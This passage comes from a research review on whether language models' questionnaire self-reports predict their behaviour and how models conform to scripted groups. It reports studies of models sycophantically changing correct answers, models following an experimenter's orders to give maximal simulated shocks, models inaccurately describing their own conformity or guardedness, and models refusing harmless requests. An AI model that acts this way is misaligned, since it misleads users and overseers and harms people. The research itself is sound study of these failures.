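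Most pairs of trait and task had an expected direction, based on earlier research on people. For example, people with better self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. In the models, about 24 per cent of the associations were statistically significant, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. But only 52 per cent of the significant associations ran in the same direction as in people, which is about what chance would produce. Across all associations, significant or not, Qwen3 235B matched the human direction in 82 per cent of cases and was the only model clearly above chance. GPT-4o matched it in 68 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 64 per cent.

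This design had little chance of finding a link, though. The settings differed only in temperature, random seed and a generic system prompt, none of which gives a model much reason to become more agreeable. Kocielnik and colleagues later used nearly the same settings on 11 models and checked whether a setting that produced a high score in one conversation did so again in another. For the Big Five traits, the correlations between the two conversations were only .01 to .10, so most of the variation between settings was random. Random variation weakens any correlation with behaviour:

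observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the behaviour)

Agreeableness had a reliability of .07 in this sense. If its true correlation with sycophancy were .20 and sycophancy were measured perfectly, the observed correlation would be .20 × √.07, or about .05. We can therefore learn little from Han and colleagues' results about whether a generally more agreeable model is also more sycophantic.

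Kocielnik and colleagues compared average scores across their 11 models. Models with higher neuroticism turned over fewer cards, as expected from research on humans, and the link was fairly strong (a standardised coefficient of .63). However, models with higher openness showed more stereotyping, the opposite of the human pattern. With eight combinations of trait and task and only 11 models, either result could be due to chance.

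Han and colleagues also tried to change behaviour by giving models an agreeable persona. They then tested how well self-reported agreeableness and sycophancy each predicted whether the persona was present. In the headline result, a rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52, while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03. Across three ways of writing the persona, the multiplier for sycophancy ranged from 0.95 to 1.38, and at least one of these effects was significant, so the persona may have had a small influence on sycophancy. A persona with strong self-regulation raised the matching questionnaire score but had no significant effect on risk-taking in the card game.

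Persona prompts did change the social media posts in the study by Serapio-García and colleagues. A friendly or anxious tone can show in a post but not in a yes-or-no answer to a moral dilemma. An agreeable character can also be kind without giving up its moral judgements, so sycophancy is a demanding test of an agreeable persona. The card game is a fairer test, because a character with strong self-control has an obvious reason to stop turning over cards.

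### Sexism and racism tests against everyday tasks

Comparing models with one another avoids the problem of random variation between settings. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They treated each model as one respondent and averaged its scores over five runs.

For each questionnaire, the researchers chose a task that people might give an assistant. To test for sexism, they had the models write reference letters for men and women, then counted words linked to gender stereotypes. To test for racism, they had the models recommend neighbourhoods to users who differed only in whether they were white or Black. A model counted as biased if it recommended better-off areas to white users. To test morality, they asked the models for advice on dilemmas such as whether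 to stand up to an authority figure, and GPT-4o judged which moral values the advice supported.

The questionnaires looked valid when compared with each other, because their scores correlated in ways also seen in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of .47), and those that valued authority more tended to agree more that women need men's protection (.43). But the scores didn't predict behaviour in the tasks. The correlations were at best weakly positive, and for sexism and racism they were negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words like "warm" and "generous", which can make a candidate seem less suited to leadership.

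The comparison covered only 16 models, leaving out one that could not follow the task instructions. If the true correlation were zero, a sample of that size would usually give a correlation between about −.5 and .5. The weak correlations therefore don't rule out a moderate link in either direction. The models also aren't independent, since several come from the same families.

Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women or Black people triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not. This would explain why models score low on the questionnaires but write biased letters. Differences in ability may also help explain why racism scores correlated negatively with bias in housing advice. Within a family, larger models tended to have lower racism scores but to give more biased advice. A small model with little information about Chicago may pick neighbourhoods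 almost at random and so treat everyone alike. A larger model has information about which areas are wealthy and which are mostly white, which it can use to discriminate. The negative correlation could then arise because size affects both measures.

Locus of control items are less sensitive than statements about race, so safety training may distort the answers less. Model size could still affect a study of control beliefs in the same way. Larger models might give more internal answers and persist longer with difficult tasks simply because they can think of more things to try. A researcher would need to compare models of similar ability or adjust for ability in the analysis.

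### Asking about one particular behaviour

The Big Five may have been the wrong measure, because broad traits predict particular acts weakly even in people, with correlations rarely above about .20. The theory of planned behaviour instead predicts a particular act from a person's intention to do it. According to the theory, three things shape that intention: whether the person thinks the act is a good idea (attitude), whether they feel that others expect it (subjective norm), and whether they think they can do it (perceived behavioural control). In people, intentions and behaviour correlate at about .47.

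This advantage depends on asking about the specific behaviour being predicted. Someone who intends to exercise more may still not go running tomorrow, so the theory's questionnaires specify the action, the context and the time. Kocielnik and colleagues wrote such items for four tasks like those in the earlier study. In one item for the card game, the model rates how strongly it intends to keep avoiding losses over the next 20 rounds. For each task, the models rated two strategies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains, in separate runs. The researchers then scored how closely each model's behaviour matched the strategy in the questionnaire.

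In one version of the experiment, the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation. In the other, the task came in a new conversation with the same settings, so the model could not see its earlier ratings. Neither version included an instruction to act consistently with the questionnaire answers. The table shows average correlations within the 11 models. The last column compares behaviour in the two versions.

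| Task and self-report | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Behaviour in the two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, intention | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Honesty, attitude | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Card game, intention | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Stereotyping, intention | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Models' stated intentions correlated with their behaviour at .40 on average when both were measured in the same conversation, excluding stereotyping. This is similar to the figure for people. Big Five scores correlated with behaviour on the same tasks at no more than .07. But the link between intention and sycophancy disappeared when the questionnaire was in a separate conversation, so the higher correlation may not show that models know what they will do, even when the questions are precise.

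The averages in the next table explain why. They show how often models changed their answer to match the user, and how many cards they turned over, with each questionnaire in the same conversation.

| Questionnaire in the conversation | Answers changed to match the user | Cards turned over |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 8.9 |
| Judging independently, or avoiding losses | 0% | 8.1 |
| Deferring when uncertain, or seeking gains | 43% | 18.9 |
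| Big Five | 17% | 13.2 |

Rating statements about independent judgement eliminated sycophancy on average, so the questionnaire had much the same effect as an instruction. Ratings and behaviour measured in the same conversation may therefore correlate because the strategy named in the questionnaire influences both. Even the Big Five questionnaire, which doesn't mention users or dilemmas, reduced sycophancy from 55 to 17 per cent. These figures show that giving ratings can change how a model does a later task. Jackson and colleagues had found that the influence can also run from a task to later ratings.

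A company that gave its assistant the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation could therefore conclude that the assistant resists pressure, when it does so only after being asked about resisting. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend using separate conversations for safety tests, since users rarely start by giving an assistant a questionnaire.

Honesty provides the best evidence that self-descriptions predict behaviour even when the questionnaire and the task are in separate conversations. Separating them lowered the correlation only from .67 to .53. However, most of the remaining correlation came from Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B, which had correlations of .86 to .97, while seven of the other models were at .15 or below. Across all four tasks together, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation after the separation, and Llama's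 rose from .38 to .66.

These correlations also rest on less information than 54 independent observations per model would provide. For honesty, sycophancy and stereotyping, each model's results formed two clusters, one for each strategy. A model can therefore get a correlation near 1 by rating one strategy higher and behaving more in line with it, which makes the correlation closer to a single comparison. The link for honesty in separate conversations was still significant in an analysis that accounted for the repeated measurements (a coefficient of .44).

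The two clusters may also explain the odd negative correlation for stereotyping. The models sorted words in much the same stereotyped way whatever the questionnaire had asked. If a model endorses unbiased sorting more strongly than fast, intuitive sorting, its behaviour will match the strategy it endorses less, which is enough to produce a negative correlation. Kocielnik and colleagues instead liken the result to the way people's efforts to suppress a bias can backfire, but no such effort is needed to explain it. When the researchers compared each model's ratings of the two strategies under matched settings, the correlation became slightly positive (.16). It is still a practical problem that these models endorse fairness and then sort words by stereotype.

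### A control belief in the card game

The same study contains the closest available test of whether a model's belief about its control predicts its behaviour. In the card game, Kocielnik and colleagues measured perceived behavioural control with three items. Two were about being able to follow the strategy in every round, which is close to self-efficacy. The third was "Following {policy} is entirely within my control, regardless of how the rounds unfold", with the strategy's name in place of {policy}.

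When both were measured in the same conversation, perceived control correlated with behaviour at .14, so the two shared about 2 per cent of their variance. The correlation ranged from .69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to −.32 for Mistral Large. In another analysis of all the models together, the coefficient was .21 in the same conversation and .03 in separate ones. Giving the models different personas did not raise the coefficient in separate conversations, which was then −.05.

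Perceived control was much more closely related to other questionnaire answers than to behaviour. Averaged over the four tasks, it correlated with intention at .51 in one version of the experiment and .49 in the other, slightly above the .43 found in people. A researcher who looked only at the questionnaire would have seen the relationship the theory predicts, and might have assumed that the answers also predicted behaviour.

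Still, the near-zero result doesn't show that control beliefs are irrelevant to what models do. A model only has to write a suitable number to follow either strategy, so it would be reasonable to rate both as fully within its control. Someone who could easily follow a cautious strategy also may not want to. In people, perceived control matters most when the act is difficult, as with quitting smoking. The instructions also told the models to answer as a participant and not to mention being an AI, so the ratings may describe an imagined person playing cards.

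The items also don't measure locus of control, because they cover the model's actions and not the results. In the card game, the player chooses how many cards to turn over, but whether one carries a penalty depends on chance. A model could correctly rate itself as having full control over its strategy and very little over its score.

A better test would use a difficult task whose result depends partly on persistence. A researcher could give an agent the adapted IE-4 in one conversation, then ask it in another to fix programs whose obvious repairs fail, and count the different approaches it tries on each before giving up. Half of the programs should be impossible to repair with the agent's permissions, because an agent that keeps trying on those as well may just be bad at noticing when it has no control.

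### A questionnaire built from what models do

The theory of planned behaviour also comes from research on people. Contreras tested whether using human constructs caused the gap by writing 300 items about language model behaviours, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, in fresh conversations. The answers fell into five groups. Responsiveness covers adapting to and engaging with the user, deference covers staying within the request and withholding judgement, and guardedness covers refusing ambiguous requests. Boldness covers original and confident opinions, and verbosity covers disclaimers, introductions and unrequested offers of help.

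The questionnaire passed the usual internal checks. Its alphas were between .93 and .97, and the same five groups appeared in each half of the data. To measure behaviour, Contreras had each model answer 20 ordinary user requests five times, which gave 2,500 responses. People recruited online rated 300 of these on the five qualities, and three language models rated all of them. No model rated responses from its own developer's models. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

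| Quality | Self-report with human ratings | Self-report with model judges | Human ratings with model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and model judges agreed fairly well on how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports were almost unrelated to the human ratings. The average correlation was .09, with a 95 per cent interval from −.07 to .18, which rules out even a moderate average correlation. The clearest failure was on guardedness, where observers agreed most. The differences between models were therefore easy to see, but the self-reports did not reflect them. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it 1.92 standard deviations above the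 mean.

Verbosity is a partial exception. Self-reported verbosity correlated at .40 with human ratings. Those ratings had a reliability of only .31, so even a perfect self-report could correlate with them at no more than √.31, or about .56, and .40 is 71 per cent of that maximum. Self-reports may do better here because disclaimers and offers of help are easy to observe and carry little praise or blame. However, the interval for the correlation runs from −.18 to .70, so the true correlation may be zero. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (.12), though it was somewhat better at predicting how often the model offered further help (.35). Few of the retained verbosity items were reversed, so a general tendency to agree could have affected the scores.

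Given these results, human vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the rating format still could. Contreras also wrote items that described a situation and offered four possible responses. How the models ranked on these items was unrelated to how they ranked on ratings of the same tendencies (average correlation −.07). A model may answer rating scales in a particular way that has little to do with how it answers anything else. Some tendencies may also have had too little chance to appear in responses to the 20 requests.

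The row for responsiveness shows how using models as judges can mislead. Self-reports correlated with the model judges' ratings at .53 but with human ratings at only .18. A researcher who had used only model judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked. The agreement between self-reports and model judges remained after Contreras adjusted for length and formatting. Models may learn a similar idea of a good assistant from similar training, and apply it both when they describe themselves and when they rate others. If so, several judges would agree with each other and share the same error.

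The evidence for this warning is suggestive. If a single shared quality explained all three sets of ratings, self-reports and human ratings should correlate at about .31 (.53 × .59) or more. The observed correlation was .18, but with 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance. The difference between .53 and .18 was significant (p = .042), but this was one of several possible tests and the p-value was uncorrected. Using at least some human ratings is still a sensible precaution, because model judges also had a known weakness here. Their verbosity ratings followed word count much more closely than people's did (.87 against .44).

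The number of models limits all comparisons of this kind. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models, twice as many as that study had. A study of locus of control would need at least as many to confirm a correlation of that size, and more if several models came from the same family.

### Self-reports that do reflect an internal state

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers at Anthropic found that some self-reports do depend on what is happening inside a model. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", they recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, when they asked it about bread, and subtracted the average for other words. They then added this pattern to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation, and asked whether it noticed an injected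 thought and what the thought was about.

Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the study, detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best setting. It made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection, so a general habit of claiming to notice such thoughts is unlikely to explain the result. The success rate was similar (18 per cent) when the prompt also invited the model to name a concept of its own choice if it noticed nothing. This makes it less likely that the model claimed to notice a thought just so it could mention the word. Injections also did not make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions.

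In the successful trials, the model reported an unusual thought before it had written the word, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own output. When the researchers changed the model's internal state in these trials, its report changed too, a link that questionnaires rarely test.

The ability was unreliable and depended heavily on the question. When the researchers asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. Even in successful trials, the model may have invented details such as an emotional reaction to the thought.

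Another experiment shows how a report can reflect an internal state and still be wrong. The researchers put a random word into the model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to write that word. The model usually said it was an accident. When the researchers also added the word's pattern to the model's activations before the reply, the model more often said it had meant to write the word, and sometimes made up a reason. Adding the pattern after the reply did not have this effect, so the model's answer depended partly on its earlier activations.

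These results are compatible with those of Contreras. In the injection experiments, the model reports on a state that exists at that moment, while in a questionnaire it reports how it usually behaves. A model could detect an unusual pattern in its activations and still have no information about how often it refuses harmless requests in other conversations. People have a similar limitation, since someone may know they are annoyed now without knowing how often they interrupt others.

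The same technique could help researchers study control beliefs. A researcher could look for the pattern that distinguishes texts about having control over a task from texts about having none, then add it while the model answers the adapted IE-4 and, in a new conversation, while it works on a difficult task. If both the ratings and the number of attempts rose, that would be evidence that one internal state affects both. The researcher would also need to test a comparison pattern, such as one for general cheerfulness, to check that the effect was specific to control.

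### Whether control beliefs should predict resistance to pressure

Sycophancy is a convenient outcome for validating a locus of control scale because researchers can count how often a model gives in. A link between the two is plausible, since someone who believes that their own actions determine outcomes may trust their own judgement, and someone who believes that powerful people decide everything may see no point in contradicting them.

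Someone with an internal locus of control doesn't necessarily think other people are wrong. A student who believes in hard work may change an answer after hearing a classmate's argument, because listening to others is one way she tries to succeed. Someone who attributes everything to luck also has no special reason to follow other people. If there is a link between locus of control and following others, it should be strongest for Levenson's powerful others dimension, and a score that combines that dimension with chance could hide the link.

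The evidence from people is not encouraging either. A 2026 study found that locus of control did not explain how susceptible people were to social influence. This is only one result, but it means that a researcher who finds no link in models can't conclude that the scale failed. In the study by Kocielnik and colleagues, even models' stated intention to judge independently or to defer did not predict sycophancy in a separate conversation, although such a specific measure would seem more likely to predict behaviour than a general one.

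A link between external scores and sycophancy would also be hard to interpret. A model that tends to agree with the IE-4's statements regardless of content may also tend to agree with users. Its external score would then correlate with sycophancy even if neither had anything to do with control. A simple check is to look at the internal score as well. If more sycophantic models score higher on both internal and external control, a general tendency to agree is the more likely explanation.

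## Measuring conformity to a group

Conformity means changing an answer towards one given by a group. Unlike a trait, it can be measured without asking a model to describe itself. The researcher chooses the question, knows the right answer and decides what the group says, so they can measure conformity by counting changed answers. The meaning of that count depends on the questions, the group and how often the model would have changed its answer without the group's influence.

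### Asch's line experiments

In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), the psychologist Solomon Asch described the experiments that most of this research copies. Groups of seven to nine male college students sat in a classroom and chose which of three lines on one card was the same length as a single line on another. The two wrong lines differed from the single line by at least three quarters of an inch. The students answered aloud in seating order. Only one student in each group, seated near the end of the row, was a real participant. Asch had coached the others to give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds.

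People who match these lines alone make mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. The 123 participants who faced a unanimous majority gave its wrong answer in 36.8 per cent of the critical rounds. About a quarter of them never conformed, and a few conformed nearly every time. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 article on how psychologists present such findings, objects that accounts of the experiment usually leave out the roughly two thirds of answers that were independent. Later experiments found somewhat less conformity. *The power of social influence* cites a meta-analysis by Bond and Smith in which 44 close replications had an average error rate of 25 per cent.

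Asch also varied the size of the majority.

| Opponents | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 31.8% |
| 4 | 35.1% |
| 7 | 37.1% |
| 15 | 31.2% |

Adding opponents beyond three made little difference, but breaking the majority's unanimity mattered much more. When one other person gave the correct answers, participants made only a quarter as many errors. Even a dissenter who was also wrong helped. Errors fell by about a third when the dissenter's line was closer to the right length than the majority's, and to 9 per cent overall when it was further off. But when a truthful partner went over to the majority after six rounds, participants gave in about as often as if they had never had a partner.

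In interviews afterwards, some participants who had yielded said they had concluded that they were wrong and the group was right. Others had suspected that the group was mistaken but did not want to spoil the results. A wrong answer can therefore come from a changed judgement or from a wish to fit in, and the error rate alone does not show which. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had yielded.

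### Conformity, sycophancy and obedience

Suppose an assistant correctly answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra. It conforms if it changes its answer to Sydney after five other participants say Sydney, and it is sycophantic if it changes its answer because the user mentions believing that it is Sydney. Obedience to authority doesn't require a change of answer, since an assistant that writes "Sydney" on a quiz sheet because its instructions demand it may still answer "Canberra" when someone asks.

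In Stanley Milgram's classic obedience experiment, 65 per cent of participants followed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, up to the maximum. In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) tested 11 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on a text version. It had 12 shock levels and an experimenter who insisted when a model refused. The models gave the final shock in 800 of 2,640 runs, ranging from 0 of 240 for Kimi K2.5 to 230 of 240 for LFM2-24B.

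### From a classroom to a prompt

To run Asch's experiment on a model, a researcher first asks a question without a group and records the baseline answer. In a new conversation, the researcher asks the same question, but the model answers after several scripted participants have all given the same wrong answer. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model correctly named Peterhouse as the oldest college in Cambridge, but answered King's College when the scripted participants had all chosen it.

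The other participants are only text, so the researcher can repeat the group exactly and change one feature at a time. The model gives its baseline answer in a separate conversation, so it cannot see that answer in the group condition. People in Asch's classroom could see the lines themselves and had to contradict what they saw in order to conform, whereas a model in the group condition works out its answer with the group's answer already in its prompt.

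The conformity rate is the share of initially correct answers that change to the group's wrong answer:

conformity rate = correct answers that change to the group's answer / all initially correct answers

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 150 of 200 multiple-choice questions correctly. The researcher asks those 150 again, first with six participants who give wrong answers and then with no group.

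| What the model answers the second time | With the group | Without a group |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 99 | 135 |
| The wrong answer chosen for the group | 45 | 9 |
| Another wrong answer | 6 | 6 |

The conformity rate is 45/150, or 30 per cent. But 9 of the 150 answers, or 6 per cent, changed to the same wrong option when no group had named it, so the group accounts for about 24 percentage points of that rate.

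Models sometimes change correct answers even without a group, partly because the software samples answers at random and partly because some correct answers were lucky guesses. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and its next guess will probably be wrong. Subtracting these changes hardly mattered for Asch, whose participants almost never made mistakes alone, but it can matter a lot on hard questions. At a temperature of zero, repeating the exact prompt gives the same answer, so the correction is zero. Even then, the longer prompt that includes the group's answers could change a close decision, whatever those answers are.

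To test whether a crowded prompt alone could change a model's answers, Zhu and colleagues had the scripted participants give randomly chosen wrong answers instead of agreeing on one. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on one set of questions barely fell, although it dropped sharply when the same number of participants agreed.

### BenchForm

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built a test called BenchForm from 3,299 multiple-choice questions on reasoning and language. They gave it to 11 models, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama and Qwen, which developers have since replaced. Each model answered under five protocols:

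- Raw: the model answers alone, which gives the baseline.
- Correct Guidance: six other participants first give the correct answer.
- Wrong Guidance: the six give the same wrong answer.
- Trust: the six answer correctly in several earlier rounds, then give a wrong answer in the last one.
- Doubt: the six answer wrongly in the earlier rounds, then give the correct answer in the last one.

Nobody tells the model which of the earlier answers were right. Weng and colleagues count any correct answer that becomes wrong, whether or not the new answer matches the group's. In the invented example above, their formula gives 51/150, or 34 per cent, instead of 30 per cent. The table shows their percentage rates for nine of the models.

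| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 95.3 | 79.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.1 | 54.6 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 | 31.5 | 91.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.2 | 15.6 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |

Weng and colleagues call all three columns conformity rates, but the Doubt column measures the opposite of conformity in the usual sense. In its last round the group gives the correct answer, so a model that answers wrongly has moved away from the group. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of 91.2 per cent means that it abandoned nearly all its correct answers once a group with a bad record agreed with them. This is a serious failure, but it comes from distrust of the group, so averaging the Doubt column with the other two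 would mix opposite tendencies.

The Wrong Guidance column is the closest to Asch's experiment. Its rates range from 9.2 to 95.3 per cent, and within each family the smallest model has the highest rate. Some models that resisted wrong groups also resisted correct ones. Under Correct Guidance, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 12.0 per cent of its initial mistakes, while the very compliant Qwen2 7B corrected 98.7 per cent.

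Llama 3 70B also conformed more to groups with a record of correct answers. When the group was wrong, the model's error rate was 14.7 per cent if the group had no history, 33.9 per cent after one round of correct answers and 44.4 per cent after five. Most of the increase came with the first round. The effect is not obviously a fault, since it makes sense to give more weight to a source that has been right before.

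Weng and colleagues varied the size of the majority by having some of the six other participants disagree with the rest. Llama 3 70B's rate under the Doubt protocol fell from 69.9 per cent with a majority of six to 32.6 per cent with a majority of three, and much of the drop came with the first dissenter. For Qwen2 72B, one dissenter instead raised the rate under the Trust protocol from about 30 to 39.9 per cent. Asch kept the majority unanimous when he changed its size, but here the majority shrank and lost its unanimity at the same time, so the effects of size and unanimity can't be separated.

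Weng and colleagues also asked two models to explain answers that had apparently changed because of the group. Llama 3 70B acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2 72B in only 7 of 260. Some denials may be accurate, because the cases included Doubt rounds in which the model had rejected the group's answer. Still, a researcher who measured conformity by asking the models would have concluded that Qwen2 72B was almost immune, although it gave up 28.9 per cent of its correct answers under Wrong Guidance.

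### Initial confidence and the group's tone

Zhu and colleagues investigated why a model conforms to a group on some questions but not others. They tested four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and had them answer after one to nine scripted participants. For multiple-choice questions, they measured a model's initial confidence as the probability it assigned to its own answer when answering alone. They then compared the questions on which the model never followed the group, at any group size, with those on which it did so at least once.

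The model was clearly more confident on the questions where it never followed the group. The result was similar for open-ended questions when the researchers estimated confidence from how well repeated answers agreed. Some conformity may therefore be sensible. A model that is only slightly more confident in one answer than another risks little by treating other people's answers as evidence, and it can't tell from the prompt that they are scripted.

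Lucky guesses are an extreme case of low confidence. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 larger open-weight models and estimated that about 12 per cent of their correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, were guesses. When four participants gave wrong answers, the models changed 22.8 per cent of all their correct answers. They changed 14.7 per cent of the correct answers that they had kept when one participant was wrong, which are less likely to be guesses. Part of this drop comes from selecting answers that had already withstood pressure, but the result shows that guessing can't account for all of the changes.

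Zhu and colleagues also varied how the scripted participants spoke. Conversational answers such as "I think it is Kings" had more influence than plain ones such as "Kings", and confident answers such as "I am sure it is Kings" had even more. Uncertain phrasing reduced conformity in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 but increased it in Mistral and Qwen2.

Hussain and Nielbo found, by contrast, that models conformed less to confident speakers. On MMLU, models reversed 18.6 per cent of their correct answers when participants stressed their certainty, compared with 22.8 per cent when participants just stated the answer. Stressing certainty lowered the rate on all three question sets and in at least 21 of the 23 models. Giving a one-line reason raised the rate slightly compared with just stating the answer, to 24.9 per cent.

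The two studies used different models and different words for certainty, and Hussain and Nielbo tried only one template for each tone. Newer models may discount unsupported claims of certainty, or "of course" may sound more natural than the wording in the later template. As with questionnaires, a researcher would need to test several wordings of each tone to find out. Until then, neither result is enough to support a general claim about how models respond to confidence.

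### What the remedies cost

Weng and colleagues proposed two ways to reduce conformity. The first replaces the usual system prompt with one that describes an independent thinker. The second asks the model to check its answer again. They judged both by an independence rate, the share of initially correct answers that stay correct under both the Trust and Doubt protocols. For Llama 3 70B, the new system prompt raised this rate from 28.6 to 40.0 per cent, and the second check raised it to 68.5 per cent. Qwen2 72B also gained from the new prompt, but after a second check its error rate under the Trust protocol rose from 30.5 to 45.0 per cent.

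Zhu and colleagues suggested two others. The devil's advocate method adds a participant who gives a different wrong answer, and question distillation replaces the list of identical answers with a single sentence stating what everyone chose. Both reduced conformity, mainly in the models that conformed most. The devil's advocate also reduced sycophancy. When a user stated a wrong belief, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B agreed with it in 25.2 per cent of cases, but in only 12.4 per cent when the prompt also contained another wrong answer.

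However, a model that ignores everyone would get a perfect score on all these tests. For each remedy, Hussain and Nielbo therefore measured both how often models kept a correct answer when the group was wrong and how often they replaced a wrong answer with the group's answer when the group was right. The table shows the average changes on MMLU, in percentage points.

| Remedy | Keeps its own correct answer | Adopts the group's correct answer |
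|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Question distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Independent persona | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Second check | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Reasoning before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 |

Each of the first four remedies made models less willing to learn from a correct group. The second check protected correct answers best but also reduced this willingness the most. This is understandable, because an instruction to be independent contains no information about whether the group is right. Hussain and Nielbo shortened some of the remedies to a single step, so the original versions might work better.

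Written reasoning was the exception, although neither of its average gains was statistically significant. In subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer, written reasoning led models to keep 7.2 points more of their own correct answers and adopt 9.6 points more of the group's. It made little difference in subjects that depend on recall.

### One question asked a hundred times

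All these studies compare one answer before group pressure with one answer after it, usually the model's most probable answer. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, instead asked six recent models the same question many times and compared the distributions of answers before and after. They ran the experiment in October 2026, with all models at a temperature of 1.

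The researchers used ten sentences with a missing word, in the style of the SAT, an American college admissions test. Each model first filled every blank 100 times in its own words. The researchers then made multiple-choice questions, each with two words and two fillers as options. In some questions, the two words were the model's most frequent answer and another it had used at least five times. In others, they were its most frequent answer and a word it had never used, which was either very close in meaning, somewhat similar or very different.

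Each model answered every question 100 times alone. It then answered 100 times after 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked whichever of the two words the model had chosen less often. The conformity shift is the change in how often the model picks that word:

Δₙ = sₙ − s₀

Here s₀ is the word's share of the answers when the model is alone, and sₙ is its share with n other participants.

Three of their questions show why a single answer is not enough to measure conformity. In a sentence about a boy at a new school, GPT-6 Sol chose "isolation" 41 times out of 100 when asked without a group, and "loneliness" in nearly all the other trials. A researcher who asked once and got "loneliness", then asked again after a group had said "isolation", would have had a 41 per cent chance of seeing the model switch even if the group had no effect. The group did have a strong effect, and with five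 participants the model chose "isolation" every time.

The second case is a real shift that would probably not show up in a single answer. GPT-6 Luna never chose "ongoing" over "relentless" to describe the destruction of the rainforest, but after ten participants had chosen "ongoing", it did so 37 times out of 100. Its most frequent answer was still "relentless", so a researcher who recorded only that answer would have reported no conformity.

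The third is a shift away from the group's answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 described a gallery as "deserted" 43 times out of 100 when alone, but only twice after ten participants had chosen that word. A conformity rate counts only changes towards the group, so this result would score the same as one where the group had no influence. Significant decreases like this occurred on only two of the 396 questions.

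The next table shows each model's average shift in percentage points. The last two columns are for words that the model had never used.

| Model | Another of its own words, 1 participant | Another of its own words, 10 participants | Unused word, very close in meaning, 10 participants | Unused word, somewhat similar, 10 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 49 | 73 | 63 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26 | 68 | 27 | 17 |
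| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15 | 39 | 33 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10 | 36 | 35 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 | 33 | 13 | 19 |

The sixth model, Gemini 4 Argon, used the same word so consistently that only two questions could test it on another of its own words. The pooled average implies a shift of very roughly 45 points on those two questions.

The ranking of the other five is also approximate, because the pairs came from each model's own words and no model had more than eight questions in the first two columns. The maximum shift also depends on the starting share, so a word that a model already chooses 41 per cent of the time can gain at most 59 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash's lead is probably real, because it also moved most on the unused words, where nearly every share started close to zero.

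Averaged over all six models, the shift towards another of the model's own words grew from 22 points with one participant to 49 with ten, but changed little after five. The shift was zero for words very different in meaning from the model's favourite. For example, ten participants could get a model to write that a surgeon remained "composed" instead of "calm", but could not get it to write "hysterical".

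The questions with very different words are the closest equivalent to Asch's lines, because the group's answer is plainly worse. The models conformed far less than people did on these questions. On the questions where they conformed most, both words usually fitted the sentence, so following the group didn't make the answer worse. A shift of 73 points shows that a group can easily change Gemini 3.8 Flash's choice between two acceptable words, but is weak evidence that the model would abandon a correct factual answer. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could lead a model far from its own view through a series of small, plausible steps. Their results make this conceivable, but they tested only single steps.

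### How far the results agree

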